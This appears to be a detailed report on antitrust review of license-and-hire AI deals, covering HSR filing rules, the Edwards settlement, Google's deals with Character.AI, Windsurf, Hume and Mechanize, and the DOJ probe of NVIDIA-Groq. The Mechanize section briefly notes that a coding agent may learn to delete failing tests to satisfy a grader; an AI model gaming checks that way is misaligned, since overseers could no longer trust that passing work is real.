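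According to Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026), the complaint's evidence of purpose included an email in which Edwards reportedly described the structure as "below the threshold! Intentional." The day after it bought JC Medical, Edwards announced a deal for JenaValve, the only other company testing the same kind of valve in US clinical trials. A court blocked the JenaValve purchase in January 2026. In July the FTC announced that Edwards would pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, the largest combined penalty ever for failing to make an HSR filing. Both companies denied breaking the law.

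### The case that license-and-hire deals are not avoidance

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article appeared on May 8, in response to the senators' letter about NVIDIA's deal with Groq. The firm drew five warning signs from the cases before Edwards:

- someone holds the shares or assets only as the buyer's agent;
- the buyer pays all or nearly all of the price before filing;
- the ownership structure changes after clearance;
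- the risk of loss, or the prospect of gain, passes to the buyer before filing;
- the parties split into steps a deal that would have needed a filing as a whole.

It found none of them in a license-and-hire deal. Nobody holds the startup's shares on the large company's behalf or plans to hand them over later. Groq stayed in business and could license its technology to other companies.

The firm also objected to the idea that intent settles the matter. It argued that companies may set a price just below the threshold specifically to avoid a filing, because they really have bought less than the law covers. Likewise, two companies could each take 49 percent of a new joint business and give an unrelated investor the other 2 percent, so that neither controls it and a purchase by the business needs no filing. That would be lawful if the investor really kept the 2 percent, but a device for avoiding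 the filing if the parties had agreed to take it over afterward. The firm compared this freedom with a taxpayer's right to arrange his affairs to owe less tax.

A license-and-hire deal looks lawful by this standard because the structure is permanent. Google did not arrange to acquire Character.AI's shares a few months later. But the list comes from a handful of settlements, all about shares, so a deal without a share purchase would be expected to match none of them. The firm acknowledged that other factors could matter and that structures without economic substance deserve scrutiny.

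The Character.AI agreement is a harder test of the argument than Groq's, because Google's payment funded a buyout of every shareholder. Yet any future profit from Character.AI goes to its employees, who now own it, rather than to Google, so the deal lacks the transfer of risk that exposed Canon. Google did gain whatever the research team produces from now on, but the earlier cases were not about a team's future work.

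The firm makes one exception, for a license that is non-exclusive only in name, such as one granted by a startup that then dissolves. The agencies could treat such a license as an asset purchase. This exception does not settle the harder case of a startup that survives but has lost the engineers who could make its technology worth licensing.

The Edwards settlement is consistent with the firm's point about pricing, because the FTC alleged that the real price was higher than $115 million and did not object to a purchase at that price as such. The settlement also helps the agencies by showing that they will look at what a payment was for, whatever the contract calls it. They could argue that much of Google's "license fee" to Character.AI paid for something other than a license. But in the Edwards case the money bought voting shares in JC Medical, which the Act plainly covers. For a license-and-hire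 deal, the agencies would have to show that the money bought something comparable.

### Know-how as an asset

Nina Fridman, a law student at the University of Chicago, argues in a comment published in June that a startup's know-how and business information are assets under the HSR Act, and that they pass to the large company through the employees. She does not claim that employees are assets, or that hiring people is enough to require a filing.

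She advises the agencies not to focus on the license. They could try to show that a license is exclusive in practice, for example because Inflection stopped pursuing its chatbot after Microsoft hired its staff. But companies would respond by relabeling the payments. Microsoft could have moved most of its license fee into the payment for Inflection's promise not to sue.

Fridman's main evidence comes from divestiture orders, which require merging companies to sell part of the combined business to preserve competition. Orders involving AMC Entertainment, Bayer and Anheuser-Busch listed know-how among the assets to be sold. A 2019 order involving US Foods counted the "unwritten knowledge of employees, contractors, and representatives" as "business information." Some of the companies agreed to these terms and told the court that they could carry out the sale. Fridman reasons that if a company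 can sell know-how, another company can acquire it.

That is a good answer to the objection that know-how is too vague to count as an asset, but it is weaker evidence that a license-and-hire deal transfers know-how. A company under a divestiture order has to hand over the know-how, usually along with the business that uses it. A startup that loses engineers may not have agreed to hand over anything beyond the license, and it keeps its documents, its code and whatever the remaining staff know. Fridman would reply that a startup that receives hundreds of millions of dollars as its team leaves has not merely lost some employees.

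She also relies on court decisions that read merger law broadly. In 1960 a federal court in New York called "acquire" and "assets" "generic, imprecise terms" and said that deciding what they cover is a practical matter. But that case was about Section 7, and the FTC has said that "asset" has a broader meaning there than in the HSR rules. A court might therefore accept know-how as an asset under Section 7 and still find that the companies did not have to file.

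Foreign authorities have gone further than the American agencies. The European Commission decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a "concentration," the European term for a merger. It noted that Microsoft had received everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had then announced a move into a different business. The Commission dropped the matter after seven member states withdrew their requests for an investigation. Germany's competition authority also concluded that taking over all the employees, combined with the financing and intellectual property agreements, was a merger, but Inflection had too little business in Germany for the authority to review it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar view before clearing the deal.

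These decisions show that experienced regulators saw the Inflection deal as a merger. They are weaker evidence of what "assets" means in an American statute, because each authority applied its own merger law. All three also considered the same deal, in which nearly the whole staff moved, and that did not happen in any of Google's deals.

### Fridman's three factors and her replies to critics

Fridman agrees that the agencies cannot review every job change and software license. She proposes three factors for deciding which deals count.

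One is the total the large company pays the startup. Officials would count every payment, whatever the contract calls it. Because the limits of know-how are hard to define, she suggests that the FTC might set a higher dollar threshold for these deals than for ordinary purchases, or write a rule only for industries such as AI.

Officials would also consider how many people moved, how important they were, and whether those who stayed could still compete. Fridman warns against exempting deals below a fixed percentage from review, because a company that pays billions of dollars for a handful of people presumably values them highly.

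Fridman's last factor is whether the large company takes over the startup's work. Signs include a license that lets the team continue much as before, and the startup closing or changing its business. Microsoft's deal with Inflection fits all three factors, as expected, because she built her argument around it.

Some critics see these deals as ordinary competition for workers, which raises pay and is normally welcomed by antitrust officials. Fridman answers that a company competing for workers pays the workers, but in these deals it also pays their former employer, and far more than a license usually costs. She cites AI licenses costing $500,000 to $50 million a year, and a drug license whose upfront payment of $240 million was the record as of 2018. The comparison is rough, as she partly acknowledges, because the AI figures are for licenses to data, not software. It is also much weaker for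 the Contextual AI deal, whose reported $80 million to $100 million is well below the drug record.

She adds that competition can go too far. Low prices usually help customers, but the law still forbids some price cuts meant to drive a competitor out of business, and a company might hire away a whole team for the same reason. She responds to the objection that many of these deals may be harmless or even beneficial by saying that reviewing them doesn't mean banning them, and that the agencies might well approve them.

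### What the public told the agencies

The public docket showed only 55 comments after the deadline, according to Epstein Becker Green. Several groups that favor lighter antitrust regulation argued that the HSR Act does not cover license-and-hire deals and that the agencies should not change that.

CCIA, a trade association of technology and communications companies, made the most detailed legal argument. It pointed to the Clayton Act's statement that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and concluded that labor cannot be an asset. It argued that a non-exclusive license is not an asset either, and that combining two things that don't require a filing does not create a filing requirement. CCIA cited FTC staff letters from 2008 and 2020 that applied this reasoning to a pair of licenses. The staff's 2002 letter about a professional services firm is more relevant because it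 covered hiring and licenses in the same deal.

Fridman's theory avoids part of this argument, because if the asset is know-how, it does not matter whether labor is a commodity. CCIA's more practical objection to her kind of test is that companies must know before closing a deal whether they have to file, but cannot reliably predict whether a startup will remain able to compete or whether the departing employees are its "core." A startup's change of direction, which is part of Fridman's third factor, may come only after the deal. The objection does not apply to her first factor, because the companies always know how much they are paying.

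CCIA said the agencies could already use Rule 801.90 against companies that deliberately avoid a filing. This is hard to reconcile with its main argument, because if neither the team nor the license can ever be an asset, officials who look past a deal's structure will never find a reportable deal, whatever the companies' motives. CCIA also wrote that the FTC's 2025 study of AI partnerships had found no systemic concerns about these deals, but the study did not examine them.

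Both CCIA and ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) argued that the deals encourage innovation. CCIA described them as a "soft landing" for struggling startups that lets specialists continue their work when the company cannot grow on its own. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, said the deals let companies earn money from their inventions and their staff's skills. It also denied that the agencies generally face an "unscrambling the eggs" problem when they challenge such deals afterward, but did not explain how a court would return a team to its old employer. ITIF's claim that acquihires involve only a transfer of labor also leaves out the license and the payment to the startup.

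ICLE, a research center that applies economics to regulation, agreed that the HSR Act does not cover the usual license-and-hire deal, but it conceded more than the others. It distinguished a truly non-exclusive license, under which the startup can offer competitors equivalent access "on commercially meaningful terms," from one that is exclusive in practice. ICLE said the agencies can sue under Section 7 when a license eliminates a company's competitive significance, whether or not the deal required an HSR filing. This is close to what Warren and Blumenthal wrote about Groq. It is debatable whether a startup can still offer equivalent access if other companies no longer want a license because its engineers have left.

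The attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Washington State and the District of Columbia supported wider reporting. Their comment, summarized in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Supports FTC and U.S. DOJ Efforts to Strengthen Merger* (2026), mentioned acquihires as one kind of small purchase that can add up over time without federal review. They asked for fuller disclosure of a company's past acquisitions. This disclosure would help officials see a pattern when a company files for a later deal, but it would not by itself require Google to report a license-and-hire deal.

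### Both readings applied to Windsurf

Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf in July 2025 is a better test than Inflection's because the two readings lead to different results.

On Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's reading, Google did not have to file. Nobody held Windsurf's shares for Google, and Google had no agreement to take them later. Windsurf's investors kept their shares and the risk of owning them. The exception for a license that is exclusive in practice does not seem to apply either, because Windsurf kept selling its product and Cognition soon bought the company. If officials treated the license and the hiring as one deal, Google would still have acquired no shares and, in the FTC staff's traditional view, no assets.

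Google's motive would matter only if officials first overcame that obstacle. Google may have wanted the researchers without Windsurf's sales staff and customers, a reason unrelated to avoiding a filing. It may also have wanted to move quickly after OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf failed, and a filing would have delayed the deal by at least several weeks. Only internal documents could show why Google chose this structure.

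Fridman reads the size of the payment as strong evidence that the deal required a filing. The filing threshold was $126.4 million. Some of the $2.4 billion may have been pay for the employees who moved, which would not count as a payment to Windsurf, but the rest would fall below the threshold only if that pay made up about 95 percent of the total.

The number of people hired supports the opposite conclusion. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed, although Google hired both founders and important researchers. The evidence on the third factor is mixed. Google's new hires went to work on AI coding, and Fridman cites a report that Google built parts of Windsurf's technology into Antigravity, its own AI programming platform. But Windsurf kept its product and customers, so Google did not replace it as Microsoft replaced Inflection.

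Fridman would probably treat the Windsurf deal as reportable, since she gives weight to very large payments and rejects a minimum percentage of staff hired. But a company's lawyer applying her factors on the day of the deal could reasonably have disagreed. The FTC would therefore have to turn the factors into a more definite rule before companies could rely on it. Fridman also says the rules must be clear and narrow.

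### Penalties and what the FTC could change without Congress

If the FTC staff member who spoke in March was right, companies have been violating the HSR Act for some time. The buyer and the seller can each be liable for up to $53,088 a day. Edwards and Genesis were allegedly in violation for 721 days, and Cooley calculates that they could have owed about $38 million each. They paid about 16 percent of the combined maximum.

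At the same rate, Google's maximum penalty for Windsurf would have reached about $27 million by early December 2026, a little over 1 percent of what it paid. Windsurf could face a penalty of the same size, which would matter far more to a startup. Both companies would cite the staff's letters in their defense. The government had no such difficulty with Edwards, because nobody disputes that buying voting shares is an acquisition.

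The other terms of a settlement can restrict a company more than the fine does. For five years, the proposed judgment against Edwards requires it to notify the FTC before acquiring any stake in a company that sells or is testing the same kind of heart valve, however small the deal. Judge Mehta refused to impose a similar duty on Google in the search case because Google's violation there had nothing to do with acquisitions. A proven failure to report a deal would be a violation connected to acquisitions. But a duty to report only ownership interests, like the one in the Edwards judgment, would not cover another non-exclusive license.

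The FTC could also act without bringing a case. Its staff could withdraw or narrow their informal advice on licenses. WilmerHale lists other possibilities, including workshops, a study under Section 6(b) and changes to the HSR rules. A new rule could, for example, treat a non-exclusive license as an asset when the buyer also hires the startup's key staff. The FTC cannot change the HSR Act, so requiring companies to report hiring alone would almost certainly need new legislation.

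The drug patent rule is the closest precedent for a new definition. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2015, accepting that the FTC could write a rule for one industry and clarify which transfers count as acquisitions of assets. The rule still covers only transfers of exclusive rights, so Fridman goes too far in taking the decision to mean that a license need not be exclusive to count. A rule on ordinary non-exclusive licenses would be a larger step.

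It would also receive less deference in court. In 2015 the judges followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges would now decide for themselves whether know-how or a non-exclusive license is an "asset."

ICLE also argued that any new reporting requirement needs better evidence than the FTC gave for its longer filing form, which the Texas court struck down because the agency had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. The FTC would have to estimate how many deals a new rule would cover and how many of those might harm competition, although companies do not report such deals now. According to Epstein Becker Green, the appeals court has paused the FTC's appeal over the form until December 31, 2026, while the agency reviews the comments.

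## What happened to the startups, and whether competition suffered

To win a case under Section 7, the government must show that a deal may substantially lessen competition, and what happened to the startups is part of the evidence. Character.AI went bankrupt a little over two years after its agreement with Google. Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf within days of Google's deal, and Hume AI kept operating under a new chief executive.

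### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When Google hired Character.AI's founders and research team in August 2024, the startup kept its chatbot app and about 100 employees. Karandeep Anand later became chief executive, and the company tried to earn more from the app.

In *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, Rijo (2026) reports figures that Character.AI gave a bankruptcy court under oath. Monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, introduced in mid-2025, added about $2.5 million in August 2026. About 12 million people used the app each month, for an average of two hours a day.

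The app was earning much more than it had under its founders, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The largest problem was the cost of running the chatbots. The Chinese-language article *Character.AI破产启示录* (Yang, 2026) puts spending on computing at $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026.

Character.AI also faced several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In October 2025 the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and eventually ended them. The lawsuits and regulators' attention scared away investors, Rijo writes.

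In September 2026 Disney hired Anand as its first chief technology officer. Siegler (2026) notes in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Anand took much of his technical team with him. Yang puts the number who went at about 65, which left Character.AI with just over 20 employees.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12. In Chapter 11, a court supervises a company while it reorganizes or sells its assets. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" over the past year and did not mention Google.

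Character.AI named the winning bidders on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and that state regulators were pushing back against the sale. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture capital fund, Octave Fund I, owns the buyer and formed it in November. Disney bid $20 million for a package that included a non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology. A Delaware court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

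Disney hired the chief executive and most of the technical staff, then bid for a non-exclusive license. Google had done much the same in 2024, but Disney's bid was less than 1 percent of what Google paid.

The two winning bids add up to about 2 percent of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid. Siegler cites the bankruptcy as a sign of "what a disaster" these deals are turning out to be. The fall in value fits the view that Google took most of what made the company valuable, but does not prove it, because the bidders in 2026 were bidding on a company with heavy losses and pending lawsuits that had just lost a second technical team.

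### Windsurf and Hume AI

Windsurf's product, customers and remaining staff went to Cognition, which makes its own AI coding agents. Customers could still get Windsurf's coding assistant from a company that competes with Google. OpenAI's planned purchase would have put all of Windsurf inside a leading AI laboratory. The number of independent coding companies still fell by one, though the direct cause was Cognition's purchase.

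Andrew Ettinger replaced Alan Cowen as Hume's chief executive in January 2026, having joined the company only the week before, according to TechCrunch's *Google reportedly snags up team behind AI voice startup Hume AI* (2026). He told TechCrunch that "we'll be infusing that into their processes," which suggests Hume expected to help Google use what it had licensed.

eWeek found BMW, Volkswagen, LG, SoftBank and Toyota among the customers on Hume's website. Ettinger's forecast of about $100 million in revenue for 2026 had support from John Beadle, whose firm AEGIS Ventures had invested in Hume, according to PYMNTS. Revenue on that scale would be good evidence that Hume remained a serious business, but both men had an interest in saying so, and they were speaking in the same month that Google hired Hume's engineers.

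### Whether Google removed a rival

The most direct harm would be the loss of an actual or potential competitor to Google. In *No Exit* (2025), Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein argue that a license-and-hire deal can harm competition just as much as a formal acquisition. The startup keeps the rights to its technology, but in their view it no longer seems able to compete with the company that licensed that technology.

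A "killer acquisition" is a purchase meant to shut down a product that might become a competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) cites an estimate that these make up 5.3 to 7.4 percent of acquisitions in the drug industry. None of Google's deals fits the description well. Character.AI's app ran for two more years, another company bought Windsurf's assistant, and Hume kept selling its products.

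If the Character.AI deal hurt competition, it probably did so by removing a developer of large language models, since the startup was expected to stop training its own. To build a case on this, the government would have to show that Character.AI could have become a significant competitor to Google's Gemini if its research team had stayed. The founders' reputation and the price Google paid suggest that it might have, but its models mainly served its own app, and it had reportedly begun to struggle before the deal.

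An article in the competition-policy publication ProMarket explains why antitrust officials might overlook this kind of loss. Antitrust law usually treats hiring as a transaction between a buyer and a supplier, because companies buy labor as they buy other inputs, and such transactions are normally presumed harmless. But a company that hires a competitor's whole team may in effect be absorbing the competitor. The article also gives the industry's answer, that a startup that wanted to keep its people could have offered them more. That answer is less convincing when the founders who would have to make the offer are leaving too, and when the startup is accepting hundreds of millions of dollars in the deal.

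The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues in *Acquihires and Antitrust* that such deals seldom affect the market for long enough to violate Section 7, because people can move again. Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI, one of Google's strongest competitors, is a good example. But labor mobility can spread talent among large companies without restoring the startup that lost it. Character.AI had already given up most of its research, and Shazeer's departure from Google did not reverse that.

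Defenders also point out that a non-exclusive license leaves the technology available to everyone else. Later events partly support them. Cognition bought Windsurf's technology even though Google had a license to it, and Disney wanted a license from Character.AI two years after Google took one. But Disney had also hired the people who knew how to use the technology, so its bid does not show that a company without them would want a license. Hume is a better test because it said it would keep supplying other AI developers that had not hired its engineers.

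### Competition for researchers

License-and-hire deals could also harm competition between employers, even if the startup never competed with Google for customers. Benkert and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model of "talent hoarding," in which a company hires people partly to keep them from a competitor.

Their model has two equally strong companies competing in one market and a startup in an unrelated one, so the loss of a rival can't explain any harm. Either company can buy the startup and put its team to work, but the team may be a good or bad fit, and each company knows only how well the team would fit its own business. One company can make an offer first. If it doesn't, or if the startup refuses, the other company can make an offer.

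The economists assume that a buyer and the startup earn more together than apart if the buyer is well suited to the startup, and less if it is badly suited. They also assume that a company loses profit when its competitor gets the team, and loses most when the team suits the competitor well.

A company badly suited to use a startup's team may still buy the startup to keep the team from a competitor. Suppose two competing companies each earn $100 million and the startup earns $10 million. If the first company is badly suited and buys the startup, it would earn $105 million, $5 million less than the two businesses earned in total before the deal. But if the second company turns out to be well suited and hires the team, the first company's profit falls to $80 million.

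If there is a 50 percent chance of that, the first company can expect to earn $90 million by doing nothing. By buying the startup for $10 million, it would be left with $95 million. It therefore buys a team that would have been more productive at the startup or at its competitor. In general, it does so when

*loss from the bad match < probability that the competitor is well suited × profit lost if the competitor gets the team.*

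With these numbers, hoarding pays whenever the probability is above 25 percent.

The effect on consumers is less clear. They lose the startup's product but may gain from the buyer's greater efficiency. Benkert and colleagues find that a ban on such purchases tends to hurt consumers when good matches are very common or very rare. Most purchases are useful when good matches are common, and when they are rare, badly suited companies don't bother to hoard talent, so the few purchases that happen are useful too. A ban has the most scope to help when good matches are moderately common.

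In the model, a company that hoards talent still uses the people it hires, but they would have achieved more elsewhere. That harm is much harder to observe than engineers left idle. This weakens the argument that Google cannot have been hoarding talent because it gave its new employees important work.

Google's largest deals do not fit the model's conditions very well, though. Hoarding is most likely when one company discovers a promising team before its competitors do, which Benkert and colleagues expect mainly with young, little-known startups. OpenAI had already tried to buy Windsurf, and Shazeer was famous among AI researchers. Hoarding is also less likely when the startup can bargain hard or when many companies compete. It is more likely when a dominant company faces a challenger, which could describe Google in search but less obviously describes its position in AI models.

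In a separate model by Heski Bar-Isaac, Justin Johnson and Volker Nocke, summarized by Benkert and colleagues, a company that buys a startup can remove the employer most likely to bid for the same workers, and then pay them less. The startup in a license-and-hire deal still exists, but if it has stopped doing research, it no longer needs many researchers. Fridman argues that these deals therefore leave workers with rare skills fewer choices.

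Pay at the top of the profession shows little sign of this so far. Fridman cites a New York Times report from July 2025 about AI researchers negotiating packages worth $250 million. Such offers suggest that the largest companies were still competing fiercely for a few people. They are much weaker evidence of what ordinary engineers were paid, or of what researchers would have earned if more startups had been bidding.

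How much these deals limit competition for talent also depends on whether the new employees can leave. American Action Forum suggests that the agencies look for non-compete agreements and other restrictions, because harm to consumers would be hard to show if those employees were free to go. Research on how long they stay is mixed. Benkert and colleagues cite studies in which employees who joined through an acquisition left at a higher rate than ordinary hires, while Fridman cites a 2026 study in which hiring whole teams made people more likely to stay.

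### Employees, investors and future startups

In an ordinary acquisition or stock market listing, everyone who owns shares has a chance to profit. A license-and-hire deal lets the large company and the founders choose whom to include. Fridman warns that some investors, like the employees left with worthless shares, get little or nothing. One investor she quotes compared it to asking, am I "on Noah's Ark or am I on the Titanic"? If people expect to be left out, they may be less willing to join or fund a startup.

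Payouts to investors have varied widely. Adept's investors got their money back without a profit, according to a Bloomberg report that Fridman cites, while the venture capital firm Accel expected $2.5 billion from Meta's deal with Scale AI.

Character.AI's shareholders did well from the Google-funded buyout, but the employees who then became the owners probably did not. The company entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and the two winning bids together include $44.7 million in cash. Creditors are paid before owners, so unless Character.AI has other money, its owners are likely to receive nothing.

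Windsurf's investors had received Google's cash and still held their shares when Cognition bought the company, so for them the deal looks much more like a successful sale than like being left with a failing company.

ICLE regards these payments as a benefit. It argues that such deals give entrepreneurs a way out and protect their reputations, which makes it easier to start another company. American Action Forum similarly calls acquisitions a vital exit for founders and investors, and says some startups now market themselves mainly as collections of talent.

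Broughman and colleagues strongly criticize license-and-hire deals, but they also take the investors' concerns seriously. They count three government challenges to startup acquisitions from 2012 to 2019 and 14 from 2020 to 2023. In their view, tougher enforcement discouraged purchases without producing more stock market listings, and companies invented ways around merger review instead. In their model, if a startup is worth more to a large company than on the stock market, blocking the sale lowers the expected return on investing in it.

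They cite a study of China in which venture capital investment and the number of new startups fell substantially after the government tightened antitrust enforcement against large internet platforms. But they are "cautiously optimistic" that stricter review and a healthy venture capital market can coexist, because startups have found other ways to let shareholders sell.

Both license-and-hire deals and a ban on them could therefore discourage new startups, in different ways. Google's four deals are too few to show which effect is larger. Comparing them would require data on who invests in AI startups, and on what terms, before and after such deals became common.

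### What would have happened without the deals

Measuring the harm would require comparing what happened to each startup with what would have happened without Google's offer. Nobody can observe the latter, and for Character.AI the plausible alternatives lead to opposite conclusions about whether the deal did harm.

Without the Google deal, Character.AI might have failed sooner. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, treats the company's losses as evidence of an industry-wide problem. That is a lot to conclude from one company, but popular chatbots would have been expensive to run whoever was in charge, and training new models would have added to the cost.

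Google's money may even have kept Character.AI running longer. By the lowest estimate, the company kept $200 million, which losses of $8 million to $9 million a month would use up in about two years. It filed for bankruptcy 26 months after the deal. Its losses probably varied, so the close match may be a coincidence.

If its founders had stayed, Character.AI might have built cheaper or better models, raised more money, or found a buyer for the whole company. Broughman and colleagues stress that Character.AI, like Inflection and Adept, had a high valuation and was not about to close. This matters legally because, under the agencies' merger guidelines, a purchase may do no harm to competition if the startup would have failed without it. However, a high valuation is weak evidence of health when investors set it more than a year before the deal, as they did with Character.AI.

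The same difficulty arises with Windsurf and Hume, whose products stayed on the market. If its founders had stayed, Windsurf might have become a larger competitor or lost its customers to better-funded companies. Even if Hume's forecast came true, it would not show what Cowen and his engineers could have built there. Founders are also more likely to accept such an offer when they privately doubt their company, so a comparison with startups that refused would be misleading unless it accounted for those doubts.

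Occasionally a deal collapses, which shows what happens to the company without it. Adobe abandoned its $20 billion purchase of the design software company Figma in 2023 under pressure from antitrust authorities. Figma went public in 2025 and ended its first day of trading worth $67.7 billion, according to Broughman and colleagues. Figma was more established than any of the startups Google dealt with, so its success is weak evidence of how they would have done. But the authorities could object while Figma was still independent and had its staff.

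## June to December 2026: the Mechanize talks and the agencies' next steps

On August 5, 2026, eleven weeks after the Contextual AI deal became public, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a much larger deal with Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that helps AI developers train coding agents. Citing four people familiar with the talks, it reported that Google would pay more than $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its roughly 35 employees. The license would be non-exclusive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

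Three former researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that measures what AI models can do, started Mechanize in April 2025. One of them, chief executive Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch. Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. It began with software because a computer can check whether code works, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*.

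### What Google wanted from Mechanize

Mechanize builds training environments, which are practice tasks for coding agents. Each contains a prompt describing the task, a working codebase, and a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts such tasks many times, and training makes the behavior that earned good grades more likely. Developers can also use the environments to test a finished model.

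The grader is the hardest part to build. If it checks only that a program passes its tests, for example, an agent may learn to delete the tests it fails. The Next Web, citing the news site RuntimeWire, reports that one engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

A license would give Google the environments Mechanize had already built. As models improve, they solve the old tasks and need harder ones, so Google would also want the people who design the tasks. This is a better commercial reason to combine a license with hiring than Google had with Character.AI, whose models were of little lasting use to Google because it was building its own.

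Google was also in a hurry. Developers generally considered its coding agents worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Days before the talks became public, Demis Hassabis had stepped back from leading Google DeepMind, and chief scientist Jeff Dean had left to start a company. A merger review would have delayed Google's hiring of the engineers. But under the test that FTC staff described in 2019, urgency does not excuse a deal structure whose advantage comes from avoiding that delay.

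### From talks to a deal

Both companies declined to comment on the talks. Neither had announced an agreement by August 25, according to *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI* (Gonzales, 2026).

On September 12 the Chinese technology site IT Home, citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the Mechanize deal. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) adds that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him as working at Google DeepMind since August. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly joined too. Most of the new employees work on mid-training, a stage between a model's broad initial training and its final adjustments.

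Guive Assadi became Mechanize's chief executive, and IT之家 expected the startup to continue its other business without its founding team. Google hired about a third of the staff, a larger share than it hired from Character.AI.

The final price is less certain because IT之家 wrote that the financial terms were public but gave only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks. It did not describe the license, so the non-exclusive terms discussed in August are the best available evidence of what Google signed. The coverage of the talks and the completed deal mentions no response from the FTC or the Justice Department.

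### Would buying Mechanize have required a filing?

The reported $1.5 billion is about 11 times the $133.9 million size-of-transaction threshold. It is also three times the $500 million valuation Mechanize announced in April 2026, when it raised $9.1 million.

Google might have been able to buy all of Mechanize at its April valuation of $500 million without a premerger filing. That price would have been below $535.5 million, so a filing would have been required only if the parties also met the size-of-person test. Mechanize had recently raised just $9.1 million, so it may have failed the test unless it had substantial money from earlier funding or from customers.

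At $1.5 billion, a purchase would have required a filing regardless of the parties' size, unless an exemption applied. The investors who set the April valuation bought less than 2 percent of Mechanize, so their price is weak evidence of what the other shareholders would have accepted four months later, when Google was offering far more.

But $1.5 billion was the value of the whole arrangement rather than a price for the company. The Next Web notes that it could be divided among license fees, salaries, founders and investors. If Google offered the new employees $900 million in pay and stock, the remaining $600 million for the license would still be above $535.5 million. Pay would have to make up almost two-thirds of the total before the rest fell below that figure. Even then, a buyer of the whole company would also have had to pay for whatever Mechanize kept.

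Mechanize thus resembles Character.AI and Windsurf more than Contextual AI. If the reported sum is roughly right, buying the startup would probably have triggered a review that the license-and-hire structure avoided. The evidence is weaker than for Character.AI, where Google's money bought out every shareholder at a reported price per share, because nobody has published how much Mechanize's shareholders received.

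IT之家 and The Next Web both wrote that the structure avoids antitrust scrutiny, but neither quoted anyone at Google giving this as the reason.

Mechanize made environments that AI developers use to build products such as chatbots and coding assistants, but it sold no chatbot or coding assistant that competed with Google's. A review would also have raised the question of whether other developers lost an independent supplier, or had to buy from one whose founders now worked for a competitor. How serious that was would depend on which developers used Mechanize's environments and how easily they could build their own or buy them elsewhere.

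### The Groq investigation

The clearest sign of enforcement after comments closed on May 26 was a New York Times report on September 9 that the Justice Department was investigating whether NVIDIA had structured its deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department opened the investigation shortly after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and had since sent NVIDIA a formal request for information.

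So the department was probably already investigating in March, when Omeed Assefi, then running the Antitrust Division, called apparent efforts to get around merger review a "red flag" and declined to discuss current matters. That month the two agencies also asked for comment on whether the HSR rules already covered such deals, while one of them was probably examining the same issue in a real case.

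The Times's sources said the department could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. This suggests that officials were focused on whether NVIDIA should have filed, not on whether the deal violated Section 7. 许's *规避反垄断审查*, a Chinese-language article on the investigation, adds that the department had not reached a conclusion and might find that NVIDIA had done nothing wrong.

An NVIDIA spokesperson called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed." *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that this statement defends the outcome without explaining why NVIDIA chose the structure.

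Stanciuc also expects the case to be hard to prove, because the question under antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. The case may well be hard, but control is not the only test. Officials could argue, without disputing Groq's independence, that NVIDIA acquired some of its assets, such as know-how.

NVIDIA's accounts may help the agencies, since they treated the deal as the acquisition of a business. Google's deals with Hume AI and Contextual AI were much smaller, and no comparable accounts are public for them, so a successful case against NVIDIA would not automatically apply to Google.

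Any fine would probably be small compared with the $17 billion price. At the maximum of $53,088 a day, counting from the announcement, NVIDIA's penalty would have reached about $18 million by December 5, 2026, or roughly 0.1 percent of the price. A court ruling that the deal was reportable would matter far more, because other companies with similar deals would face the same question. However, the main cases about avoiding HSR filings ended in settlements. If NVIDIA also settled, the government's complaint would show how officials interpret the rules, but no judge would have ruled on that interpretation.

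The investigation may also draw political attention. Groq's investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner. Analysts reportedly think this makes the case more sensitive, though his involvement is not evidence that anyone has interfered.

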